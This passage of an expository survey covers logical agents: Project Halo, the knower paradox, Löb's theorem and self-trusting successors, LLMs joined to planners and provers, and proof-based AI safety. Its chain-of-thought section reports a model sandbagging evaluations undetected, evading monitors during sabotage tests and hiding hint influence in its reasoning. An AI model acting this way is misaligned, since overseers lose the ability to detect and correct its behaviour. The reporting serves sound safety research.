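For the main test, one experienced user in each subject encoded part of a textbook. These users could check their work against reference questions, but not against the new questions that teachers wrote for the evaluation.

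| Subject | Reference questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 76% | 47% |
| Physics | 79% | 36% |
| Chemistry | 73% | 18% |

(These figures come from a chart. The article's text puts physics above 40% on the new questions.)

Gunning and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse in chemistry. AURA had no way to enter step-by-step procedures, and the chemist had fitted the knowledge too closely to the reference questions. Cycorp had worried about this kind of overfitting in the pilot.

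Newcomers could learn to do the encoding. After 120 hours of work, one biologist's knowledge base answered 21% of a selected set of new questions, and after 300 hours it answered 60%. An experienced user's knowledge base also reached 60%, with work limited to 120 hours. Each of these results comes from a single person. A team of three biologists working with a company in India then encoded the same pages and scored 75% on all the new biology questions, against 47% for SRI's expert, though the team and the expert had worked under different conditions.

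The evaluation was also supposed to measure AURA's explanations, but the article reports scores only for correct answers, so it doesn't show whether explanations had improved since the pilot.

### From textbook to Aristo

Vulcan next planned to encode a whole biology textbook. The result was *Inquire Biology*, an electronic textbook that used a knowledge base to answer readers' questions. In a small trial that Chaudhri and colleagues reported in 2013, students who used it did better on homework and a quiz than students with the printed book.

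Paul Allen opened the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2014, and its Aristo project took up the aim of passing science exams. Peter Clark, who had worked on SRI's system in the Halo pilot, led Aristo. Vulcan's project is over, and in July 2025 the research registry RRID marked it as no longer in service.

Aristo moved away from encoding textbooks by hand. In 2019 it correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams in a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds, mainly thanks to language models. That exam was easier than the AP papers, and the score counted only answers, not explanations.

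## What a logical agent cannot prove about itself

The systems in Project Halo lost marks mostly because their knowledge was missing, wrong or hard to use, and more work could have fixed much of that. Suppose an agent's knowledge base held every fact it needed, an accurate description of its own program and a reason for each of its goals. The agent still could not prove certain statements about its own reasoning. Theorems of logic rule out such proofs, so more knowledge or a faster computer would not help.

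If a nurse tells the hospital robot, "The medicine has gone from the shelf, and you don't know it," her statement may be true as she begins to speak, but the robot can never know it. If it did, it would know that the medicine had gone, and the second half would be false. Philosophers call "p, but I do not believe p" a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) connects sentences that an agent cannot believe or know with sentences that become false when somebody announces them. The nurse's sentence is a minor problem, because the robot can store the first half and ignore the second, but sentences that refer to themselves are a bigger problem.

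### Sentences about sentences

An agent that describes its own knowledge needs names for sentences, as the hospital robot did for its goals. Gödel supplied them systematically by giving every sentence a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about sentences. Logicians write ⌜p⌝ for the number, or quotation, of the sentence p. The formula K(⌜p⌝) means that the agent knows p.

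One can avoid quotation by treating K as an *operator*, which goes directly in front of a sentence, as "not" does. But Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, points out that people also talk about knowledge without stating what is known, as in "John knows everything Sally knows." An operator needs a particular sentence after it, and here there is none. A robot would have the same difficulty reporting "I believe everything the pharmacist told me."

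Quotation makes self-reference possible, even if nobody allows the words "this sentence". The philosopher W. V. Quine showed how with a trick that works in English too:

```
"yields a sentence the robot does not know when added to its own quotation"
yields a sentence the robot does not know when added to its own quotation.
```

The first line is a phrase in quotation marks, and the second is the same phrase without them. Together they make a sentence that refers to itself, because it describes the sentence formed by writing the phrase after its own quotation. Gödel proved that the same construction works in any language with basic arithmetic. For any property the language can express, there is a sentence that is true exactly when that sentence has the property.

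### The knower paradox

Call the sentence above g. It is true exactly when the robot does not know g. Now make three assumptions:

- Whatever the robot knows is true.
- The robot knows this about g. That is, it knows "if I know g, then g is true".
- If the robot knows something, it also knows what follows from it by a short proof.

Together they lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot knows g. Then g is true. But g is true only if the robot does not know it, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot does not know g.
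2. If the robot does not know g, then g is true. So g is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 used only the construction of g and the statement "if the robot knows g, then g is true". The robot knows that statement and can follow the same two steps. So the robot knows g.
4. This contradicts step 1.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this *knower paradox* in 1960, using a slightly different sentence. They came to it through the puzzle of a teacher who announces that an exam will fall on a day the class will not foresee. Jerzak explains that the announcement can be read as adding "or else you can't know the very sentence I'm uttering". In 1963 Montague derived a contradiction from the first assumption and a rule that the agent knows whatever the system proves.

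The argument needs the third assumption for only one consequence, the one in steps 1 and 2, as *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* points out. Nobody knows all the consequences of what they know, but a robot that can reason should be able to follow two steps.

Logicians have found several ways to avoid the contradiction, and each restricts the agent in some way. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) weakens the second assumption. Everything the agent knows is still true, but the agent no longer knows this in every case. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, adds a separate predicate for truth. His system can prove that everything the agent knows is true. However, it can infer g from "g is true" only when it has proved "g is true" without relying on a supposition. This blocks step 1, which makes that inference under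 a supposition.

Jerzak keeps all three assumptions and changes the logic instead. Sentences like g get a value halfway between false and true, and deriving a contradiction from such a sentence no longer proves it false. QA3 found all its proofs by contradiction, so a designer who used this logic would have to limit that method to sentences that are either true or false.

Montague preferred to treat such notions as operators. Grim (1993) calls this common view seriously incomplete, and Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues that operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference. Perlis also showed that such notions can be treated consistently using quotation. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that philosophers have wrongly neglected the quotation approach for fear of Montague's paradox.

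*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's related theorem that a machine cannot know both that its knowledge is true and which program it is. If it knows that it is program number *e*, it knows that "I know p" holds exactly when program *e* eventually outputs p. The claim that program *e* eventually outputs p is a statement about numbers, so one can build a version of g from it, even if K is an operator. An agent can therefore have an accurate account of its own decision procedure, but only if it does not also know, in general, that it is never wrong.

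### Löb's theorem

People disagree about what knowledge is, but whether a given system can prove a sentence is a definite mathematical fact. Write □p for "the agent can prove p". In 1955 Martin Löb proved this about any agent whose logic includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

```
If the agent can prove  □p → p,  then it can prove  p.
```

The formula □p → p means "if I can prove p, then p is true". By Löb's theorem, a careful reasoner can prove this formula only for those p that it can prove anyway, although one would expect it to accept the formula for every p. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes the result as a generalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

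It follows quickly that a consistent agent cannot prove the general statement "whatever I prove is true":

```
1   the agent proves:  □p → p, for every sentence p      supposition
2   so it proves:      □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1                  a special case of 1
3   so it proves:      0 = 1                             Löb's theorem
```

An agent that proves 0 = 1 is inconsistent, so a consistent agent cannot prove line 1.

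Löb's own proof uses a sentence L constructed to be true exactly when □L → p is true:

```
1    □p → p                 assumption
2    L ↔ (□L → p)           construction of L
3    □L → □(□L → p)         from 2
4    □L → (□□L → □p)        from 3
5    □L → □□L               the agent can check proofs
6    □L → □p                from 4 and 5
7    □L → p                 from 6 and 1
8    L                      from 7 and 2
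9    □L                     lines 1 to 8 are a proof of L
10   p                      from 7 and 9
```

Line 3 holds because a proof of L, together with line 2, gives a proof of □L → p. Line 4 holds because proofs of "if A then B" and of A together make a proof of B. Line 5 holds because checking a proof of L is a calculation, and the agent can prove the result of any finished calculation. The remaining lines follow by ordinary reasoning with "if".

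An agent can still rely on a proof it has found. If the robot has proved that a route is 70 metres long, it can use that conclusion without first proving that its proofs are reliable. The difficulty arises when an agent must rely on proofs it has not seen.

### Approving a successor

An agent is in that position when it considers replacing itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

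Suppose the hospital robot may act only if it has proved that the action is safe. It is considering whether to install a faster version of its software, which follows the same rule and uses the same logic. Installing software is an action, so the robot has to prove that whatever the new version does will be safe. It can prove that the new version will do *a* only after finding a proof that *a* is safe. To finish the argument, it needs

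```
□safe(a) → safe(a),   for every action a
```

If the robot can prove that any action it proves safe really is safe, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that every action is safe, including driving down the stairs. So either it cannot approve a version of itself that reasons just as it does, or its safety rule forbids nothing.

The robot could avoid the problem by checking in advance every action the new version would take, but Fallenstein and Soares (2015) explain in *Vingean Reflection* why this is not enough for successors that may be far more intelligent than the agent that builds them. An agent that could already work out all of its successor's decisions would have little reason to build it, so the agent's trust in its successor has to rest on general reasons.

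One remedy is to give each successor a weaker logic. A system can prove the soundness of a suitably weaker one, so an agent using system 10 can approve a successor using system 9, which can approve one using system 8, and so on. But each agent can prove less than its builder, and the chain ends after ten steps. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* examines a sequence of agents that all use the same system. It starts with a case in which the agents fail to trust one another, although a sensible sequence would continue indefinitely.

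Another proposal is that the agent should believe, without a proof, that its logic is sound. According to *escaping the loebian obstacle*, it could then accept proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic. A commenter replied that this only creates a new system, made up of the old logic and the belief that the old logic is sound. The agent can trust others that use the old logic, but it does not have the belief that the new system, which it now uses, is sound. This objection seems right, though one added belief may be enough for a designer who needs only one or two generations of successors.

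### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value never strictly prefers to modify itself.

One of Demski and colleagues' assumptions excludes situations in which an agent fails to coordinate with itself. For example, someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, although it would do better if somebody had fixed both choices at green. Excluding such cases comes close to assuming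 that the agent already approves of its own decisions, and they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". In another of their results, the agent chooses its whole course of action in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self.

Paul Christiano had earlier looked for probabilities that an agent could apply to statements about those same probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced his work as a new approach to the problem of successors. His condition was roughly:

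```
if  a < P(p) < b,  then the agent is certain that  a < P(p) < b
```

Because a and b can be arbitrarily close together, the agent can know its own probabilities to any accuracy, though never exactly. Christiano and his colleagues proved that such probabilities exist, but their proof gave no program for computing them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and keeps revising them. The paper explains the design by analogy with a stock market, where each statement is a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The prices must be set so that no fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

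*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows how this program handles a sentence related to g, one that is true exactly when the program gives it a probability below 50% on a certain day. If the program gave it 40%, the sentence would be true and a trader could profit by buying; at 60%, it would be false and a trader could profit by selling. Over a series of such sentences, the probabilities approach 50%. It is too hard for the traders to predict whether a particular probability will fall just above or just below 50%.

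A logical inductor, as Garrabrant and colleagues call such a program, also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This provides some of the self-trust that proof could not. But the guarantees hold in the long run, and a user cannot tell from them how far to trust a probability the program assigns today. The program is also much too slow for practical use. It only forms beliefs, so a designer who wanted it to approve a successor's actions would have to add a way of choosing them.

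### What the theorems leave open

Löb's theorem and the knower paradox do not prevent an agent from stating its goals. The hospital robot can also follow its causal links from the charger to the ward, because the links are a finite record that it only has to read. If its code is among its data, it can even prove particular facts about that code. For example, it can work through the tie-break line by line and prove that it will choose a route starting with a 20-metre corridor over one starting with a 30-metre corridor. In principle, an agent could find a programming error like Remote Agent's deadlock this way. Because logic is only semi-decidable, no method can answer every question about programs, but this applies equally to other agents' programs.

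Several researchers have built or designed logical systems that use this freedom. Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, which he described in 1980, was a proof-checking program at Stanford with a separate theory, META, about its other theories. If META contained a proof that every equation of a certain form has a certain solution, a user could apply that result to one such equation and carry the answer back into ordinary arithmetic, without a long proof there. A rule let FOL conclude p once it had proved in META that p was a theorem. Löb's theorem causes trouble for the conditional "if p is provable, then p", but not for this rule, which applies only to finished proofs.

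*Autoepistemic logic*, which Robert Moore (no relation of G. E. Moore's sentence) introduced in the 1980s, concerns what an agent can conclude from its own ignorance. In his example, a man concludes that he has no elder brother because he would know about one. The hospital robot could reason in the same way about its order, with B for "I believe":

```
cancelled → B cancelled       if somebody had cancelled it, I would believe so
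¬B cancelled                  I do not believe so
therefore ¬cancelled
```

Moore defined the beliefs of an ideal agent with premises A as a set T that satisfies

```
T  =  everything that follows from
      A  ∪  { B p : p in T }  ∪  { ¬B p : p not in T }
```

The agent's beliefs are whatever follows from its premises and a complete, correct list of what it does and does not believe. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, so no program can produce that list in general. The definition also allows circular beliefs. If the only premise is B p → p (if the agent believes p, then p is true), one acceptable set of beliefs leaves out p, and another includes p only because the agent believes it.

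In *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy proposed that designers build robots that observe their own beliefs, intentions and goals, write sentences about them, and keep a journal of their past actions and thoughts. He noted that a stack of subgoals is not enough for this if the program can only obey the stack and not observe it. A robot would also need to work out that it doesn't know something. Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving in general that its knowledge leaves a question open, so McCarthy suggested that it could pick out the relevant facts and look for a situation in which they are all true and the statement in question is false. He did not present a robot that did this.

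*Active logic*, developed by Donald Perlis and colleagues, replaces the ideal agent with one whose reasoning takes time. At each step the agent has a finite list of beliefs, from which it derives some new ones for the next step. To find out whether it believed at step 12 that the order was cancelled, it only has to check the list for that step. Self-reference also causes fewer problems. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the agent does not believe it at step 5. If the agent did not believe it at that step, it can safely conclude at step 6 that the sentence was true. The drawback is that "I do not know" means only that the agent has not derived the answer yet.

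*Conditional Partial Plans for Rational Situated Agents* (Nowaczyk, 2008) bases its design for a planning agent on active logic for this reason. The agent has to decide in the middle of a problem whether to think further or act on its partial plan. It also has to recognise what it does not know, so that it can choose actions to find out. Nowaczyk illustrates the design with Wumpus, a game in which an explorer has to avoid hidden dangers. A record of these decisions would show when the agent stopped searching and why, an influence that the hospital robot's explanations left out.

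EPILOG, which Lenhart Schubert and colleagues developed at the University of Rochester, comes closest to answering questions about itself in conversation. Its language allows quotation, so it can use general statements about sentences and predicates. In 2008 Fabrizio Morbini and Schubert described how it answered "Do pigs have wings?" No one had entered the fact that pigs lack wings, but EPILOG's knowledge implied that it knew the main body parts of familiar animals. Since it did not know of any wings on pigs, it could answer no. When asked what it knew about the appearance of pigs, it had to search its stored sentences for those whose predicates describe how things look.

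These answers depended on somebody having given EPILOG true information about the extent of its own knowledge. If EPILOG had known less about animals than that information implied, it would have denied real features with the same confidence. Both questions were about what EPILOG knew rather than what it was trying to do, so the answers are evidence that a logical system can reason about its beliefs, but only indirect evidence that it can reason about its objectives.

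### People cannot prove it either

Löb's theorem does not prevent a logical agent from explaining itself. The agent needs records and stored reasons to do so, but it does not need a general theorem about its own proofs. People likewise explain their aims every day without proving that their reasoning is sound. A nurse can tell a colleague why she is going to the pharmacy without proving that everything she believes is true.

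But people's explanations of their own choices are often unfaithful, so the comparison with people does not show that an agent's explanations are faithful. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked for their reasons, no shopper mentioned position. The shoppers had something like the hospital robot's tie-break and did not know it. Accepting human standards of explanation for a robot therefore means accepting this kind of mistake too.

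The reply also does not help someone who wants a guarantee before an agent replaces itself with a version that nobody can supervise. People hand over responsibility without proof, but they usually rely on a successor's record and can often take the responsibility back. An agent could do the same, and its designers would then have to judge how much evidence is enough. Even a proof by the agent of its own soundness would not settle the matter for them, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including the sentence that everything it proves is true.

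## Language models joined to logical planners and provers

Cycorp's staff encoded common-sense knowledge by hand for four decades, and the teams in Project Halo spent about $10,000 to encode each page of chemistry. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can turn an English sentence into a logical formula in seconds. Designers have therefore begun to let language models write the formulas while planners and theorem provers do the reasoning. *LOGICPO* (2025) gives the example of Logic-LM (2023), in which a language model translated a problem into logic and a standard solver worked out the answer. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models in a similar way in 2023.

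This removes the old obstacle only if the formulas express what the person meant.

### A correct plan for the wrong goal

Suppose there is an infection on Ward 2, and a nurse asks the hospital robot to take some medicine to Ward 3 without going there. A language model translates her request into PDDL, the usual language for planning programs. A planner finds a plan, a separate program checks it, and the language model reports back in English:

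```
request   take the medicine to Ward 3 but keep out of Ward 2

goal      (and (at medicine ward3)
               (not (at robot ward2)))

plan      pick up the medicine in the pharmacy
          go from the pharmacy to Ward 2
          go from Ward 2 to Ward 3
          put the medicine down

check     each action is possible, and the goal is true at the end

answer    the medicine will go to Ward 3, and the robot
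          will keep out of Ward 2
```

A goal in basic PDDL describes only the final situation. The robot ends up on Ward 3, so "not on Ward 2" is true, although it has just driven through the infected Ward 2. The planner solved the problem it received, and the checker correctly approved the plan. Neither program received the nurse's sentence, so neither could detect the mistake. The answer then repeats her words, which makes it look as if the robot has understood her.

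A correct translation must include a condition that applies to the whole journey. *Linear temporal logic*, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually", can express that condition as "always not at(robot, ward2)". *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes Lang2LTL, a program that translates navigation commands into this logic for a planner.

Errors can enter at other points too. The model may leave a condition out of an action description, put the medicine on the wrong shelf in the initial state, or misreport a good plan at the end. A solver will detect a missing bracket or an unreachable goal, but not a well-formed problem that differs from the intended one.

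### How well models translate

Current models are good at translating goals when people have supplied everything else. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that their company's employees had written in everyday English. Some goals came from standard planning problems and others from situations like those in video games. Half of them could not be expressed with the predicates and objects available, and the correct response was to flag them. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time, and only one of the 540 responses had invalid syntax.

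The published rates imply 33 errors. In 18 of them, the model wrote a goal for a request that could not be expressed, as in the Ward 2 example. In another five, it wrote the wrong goal for an expressible request. So in about two-thirds of the errors, the model wrote a well-formed goal that would have gone on to the planner. An earlier version of the instructions had caused many more errors of the first kind, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

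Experts wrote the action descriptions for this test, and Balyo and colleagues think language models cannot yet replace them. In their business, an expert describes a game once and testers then use the description for hundreds of goals, so the saving is still considerable.

Writing a whole planning problem, including the objects and the starting situation, is harder. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on a test called Planetarium, more than 96% of the problems that models wrote had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Planetarium dates from 2024, and the scores probably reflect models of that time, so newer ones may do better. But the gap has not closed. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Silveira and Martins had a language model write problems and repair them using error messages from the planner and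 criticism from another model. A planner could often solve a problem that did not match the reference version. When the problems involved numbers and durations, repairs could make more of them solvable, but matching the reference remained difficult.

Testing the meaning of action descriptions usually requires correct descriptions for comparison. *SPAR* (2025), which concerns drones, checks whether plans made with each description work under the other. If a model describes how the hospital robot moves but omits the battery, plans made with its description will fail under the correct one because the robot will run out of power. If the model instead adds a needless condition, such as an empty corridor, some correct plans will fail under its description. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) gives the model feedback from known plans and from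 *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. Both methods depend on existing correct descriptions or plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that new domains, where people most need help, have no such reference.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations into first-order logic without a reference translation. Their program uses a formal grammar of English to work out what a sentence can mean. For example, "every nurse has a key" has two readings:

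```
∀n ( nurse(n) → ∃k ( key(k) ∧ has(n, k) ) )      each has some key
∃k ( key(k) ∧ ∀n ( nurse(n) → has(n, k) ) )      all share one key
```

A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to a reading that the grammar allows. If the model writes that every key belongs to a nurse, the formula matches neither reading, and the program rejects it or prompts the model again. If the grammar cannot handle a sentence or the solver cannot decide, the program neither accepts nor rejects the formula. A formula that matches the wrong reading would presumably pass, since the sentence alone doesn't show which one the speaker meant. The method still depends on knowledge that experts have written down, though about English grammar rather than the world.

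Choosing consistent predicates is another difficulty. If a model translates one sentence about umbrellas with protects-from-rain(x) and the next with protects(x, rain), a prover cannot connect the two. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) found that giving models the right predicate names helped greatly, but that training them to find the names first did not work well. Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes made it replace a correct formula with a wrong one.

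Scores for this kind of translation are uncertain because the standard test sets contain mistakes, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. The 2025 study planned to correct errors in one of these sets, MALLS, and *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) is devoted to correcting both sets.

### Why mathematics is easier

Language models and logical checkers have worked best together in mathematics. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks formal proofs using a small trusted part called the *kernel*. A language model can propose any step, because the kernel rejects those that do not follow. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the proof assistant Lean, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the use of proofs in AI safety, reports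 that success on a set of formal competition problems called miniF2F rose from 26% to 63% within a year. In April 2025 the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reported 88.9% on miniF2F.

Similar methods work for software because a program is also a formal object. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple explains that a kernel is harder to cheat than a set of tests because an AI system can write code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs, while a proof has to cover every case.

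Mathematical terms have exact definitions with no unstated exceptions. No action changes whether seven is prime, so neither the frame problem nor the qualification problem arises in mathematics. An instruction such as "Keep out of Ward 2" is less exact, so someone has to decide whether the robot may put one wheel over the threshold, or enter to let a bed pass.

Even in mathematics, the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0, which most readers would call false. The proof is correct for Lean's definition of subtraction, but a person has to notice that this definition is not the usual one.

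### Planning without a planner

A language model can also try to find the plan by itself. Early models often failed at this, even on the puzzles in PlanBench, a 2022 test that used at most five blocks. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan, and proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework in which models suggest plans and other programs check them. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, a well-known planner, and still concluded that the models needed a classical planner to perform consistently.

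Newer models have overturned that conclusion. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains. Some involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models received the tasks in PDDL and had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner, to test whether the models relied on familiar words.

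| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 (language model) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 0 | 0 |

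Gemini's lead came from two domains. One involves making sandwiches for children. In the other, a man walks along a one-way path and has to collect enough single-use spanners to tighten all the nuts at the end. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these two domains, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. The spanner tasks probably mislead planners whose heuristics ignore the facts that actions make false. Such heuristics treat a used spanner as still usable, so one spanner seems enough to tighten every nut.

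The planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. The comparison also tested only whether each system could find any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. Companies have released stronger language models since, so the scores probably understate what such models can now do.

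The two methods can also work together. In *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), a language model helped divide a large problem into smaller ones for a classical planner. The combination solved over 95% of the tasks in three domains, but the plans were of somewhat lower quality.

These experiments show that language models can plan from first principles. They don't show whether the models could write the action descriptions they planned with, because all 360 tasks were already in PDDL. People had already formalized the knowledge, the step at which Cyc failed and which slowed Project Halo.

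### Two accounts of the same decision

If the nurse asks why the robot went through Ward 2, a program can follow the causal links in the plan and answer that going through Ward 2 let the robot reach Ward 3. If she asks why the robot didn't avoid Ward 2, the program can answer by replanning without it. Both answers are faithful to the formal problem, but neither shows that the goal misstated her request. To discover that, she would have to read the goal and know that it covers only the final situation. An engineer who knows PDDL could find the faulty line and replace it.

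A language model can also produce an explanation from its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. This resembles a proof trace, but no rule guarantees that the answer follows from it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the rest, the models gave reasons that left out what had changed their answers, as did the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

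Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought to check whether it was recalling similar planning tasks from its training. In these, the model often identified four of the domains despite the random names, but never the other four. It solved almost as many tasks in the latter four as it had with ordinary names, so they concluded that recall could not fully explain its success. Their argument assumes that the model would have written down that it recognised a domain, and the experiments with hints show that this is not a safe assumption. The results with random names are still strong evidence of general planning ability.

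Researchers also read chains of thought to catch harmful behaviour, and this may be getting harder. *Monitorability* is how well a person or another program can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Forkast reports that the score for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

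These findings come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The results suggest that Astra can conceal its reasoning when asked to, but they don't suggest that it usually does. They still weaken the case for treating a clean chain of thought as proof that nothing is wrong. OpenAI also called for methods of examining models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

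Part of the concern is about Astra's design. An ordinary language model passes its data through a fixed series of layers for each word it writes, so it has to do long calculations partly in text. Astra can run the data through some layers repeatedly, which lets it do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

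A planner lets people check part of the process, but what led the language model to write a particular goal remains hidden in its network. People can test for causes by changing the request. If the nurse leaves out the words about Ward 2 and the line `(not (at robot ward2))` disappears, those words caused the line. This shows that the model responded to her instruction, but not that it translated the instruction correctly.

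### Basing safety on proofs

Another approach is to check what an AI system proposes to do without relying on its account of itself. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such methods, which they called *guaranteed safe AI*. Each has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the actions meet the specification, assuming the world model is right. For the hospital robot, the world model might cover the corridors, the doors and how far the wheels slip. The specification might be that the robot's chance of entering Ward 2 on any delivery is less than one in 10,000. The robot would carry out only plans that came with a proof of this.

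*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that use software tools. The system checks a proof before it runs an operation the agent requests. This requires no model of how the agent reasons, but the formal description must cover every relevant change that can happen while the operation runs, including changes made by others.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds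 similarly says of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort examining the threats directly.

The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, accepts that the guarantees are relative to a model but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is true. For example, a proof that a machine will not overheat needs only a reliable statement that its temperature stays below 50 degrees, not the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, safer system if they differ. Designers can specify which situations a system must avoid without describing everything people want. The post adds that every approach to safety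 makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least writes them down for people to inspect. It recommends the approach for systems such as power grids and supply chains, not for chatbots.

The reply about vagueness covers imprecise models, but not models that leave something out. In one of the post's examples, a program would certify that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins lets it into human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which the post describes as acceptable for the sake of caution. But Dickson had mentioned that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it into a cell with gene-editing tools, and a proof about how viruses enter cells would not cover that. The monitor helps only if it measures what the model left out, and does so before the harm is irreversible.

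The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. It has narrowed its aims. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI models for the work, because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that governments have become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Dalrymple advises the programme, which is due to end in 2027. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to see whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

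Part of Dickson's objection doesn't apply to cybersecurity, because much of what has to be modelled there is software. Verified components have also withstood sustained attacks by security testers in an earlier American programme, on real systems including a helicopter with people aboard. But Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and check carefully. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and show people surprising cases. Such a tool could show the nurse a route that satisfies the formal goal but goes through Ward 2.
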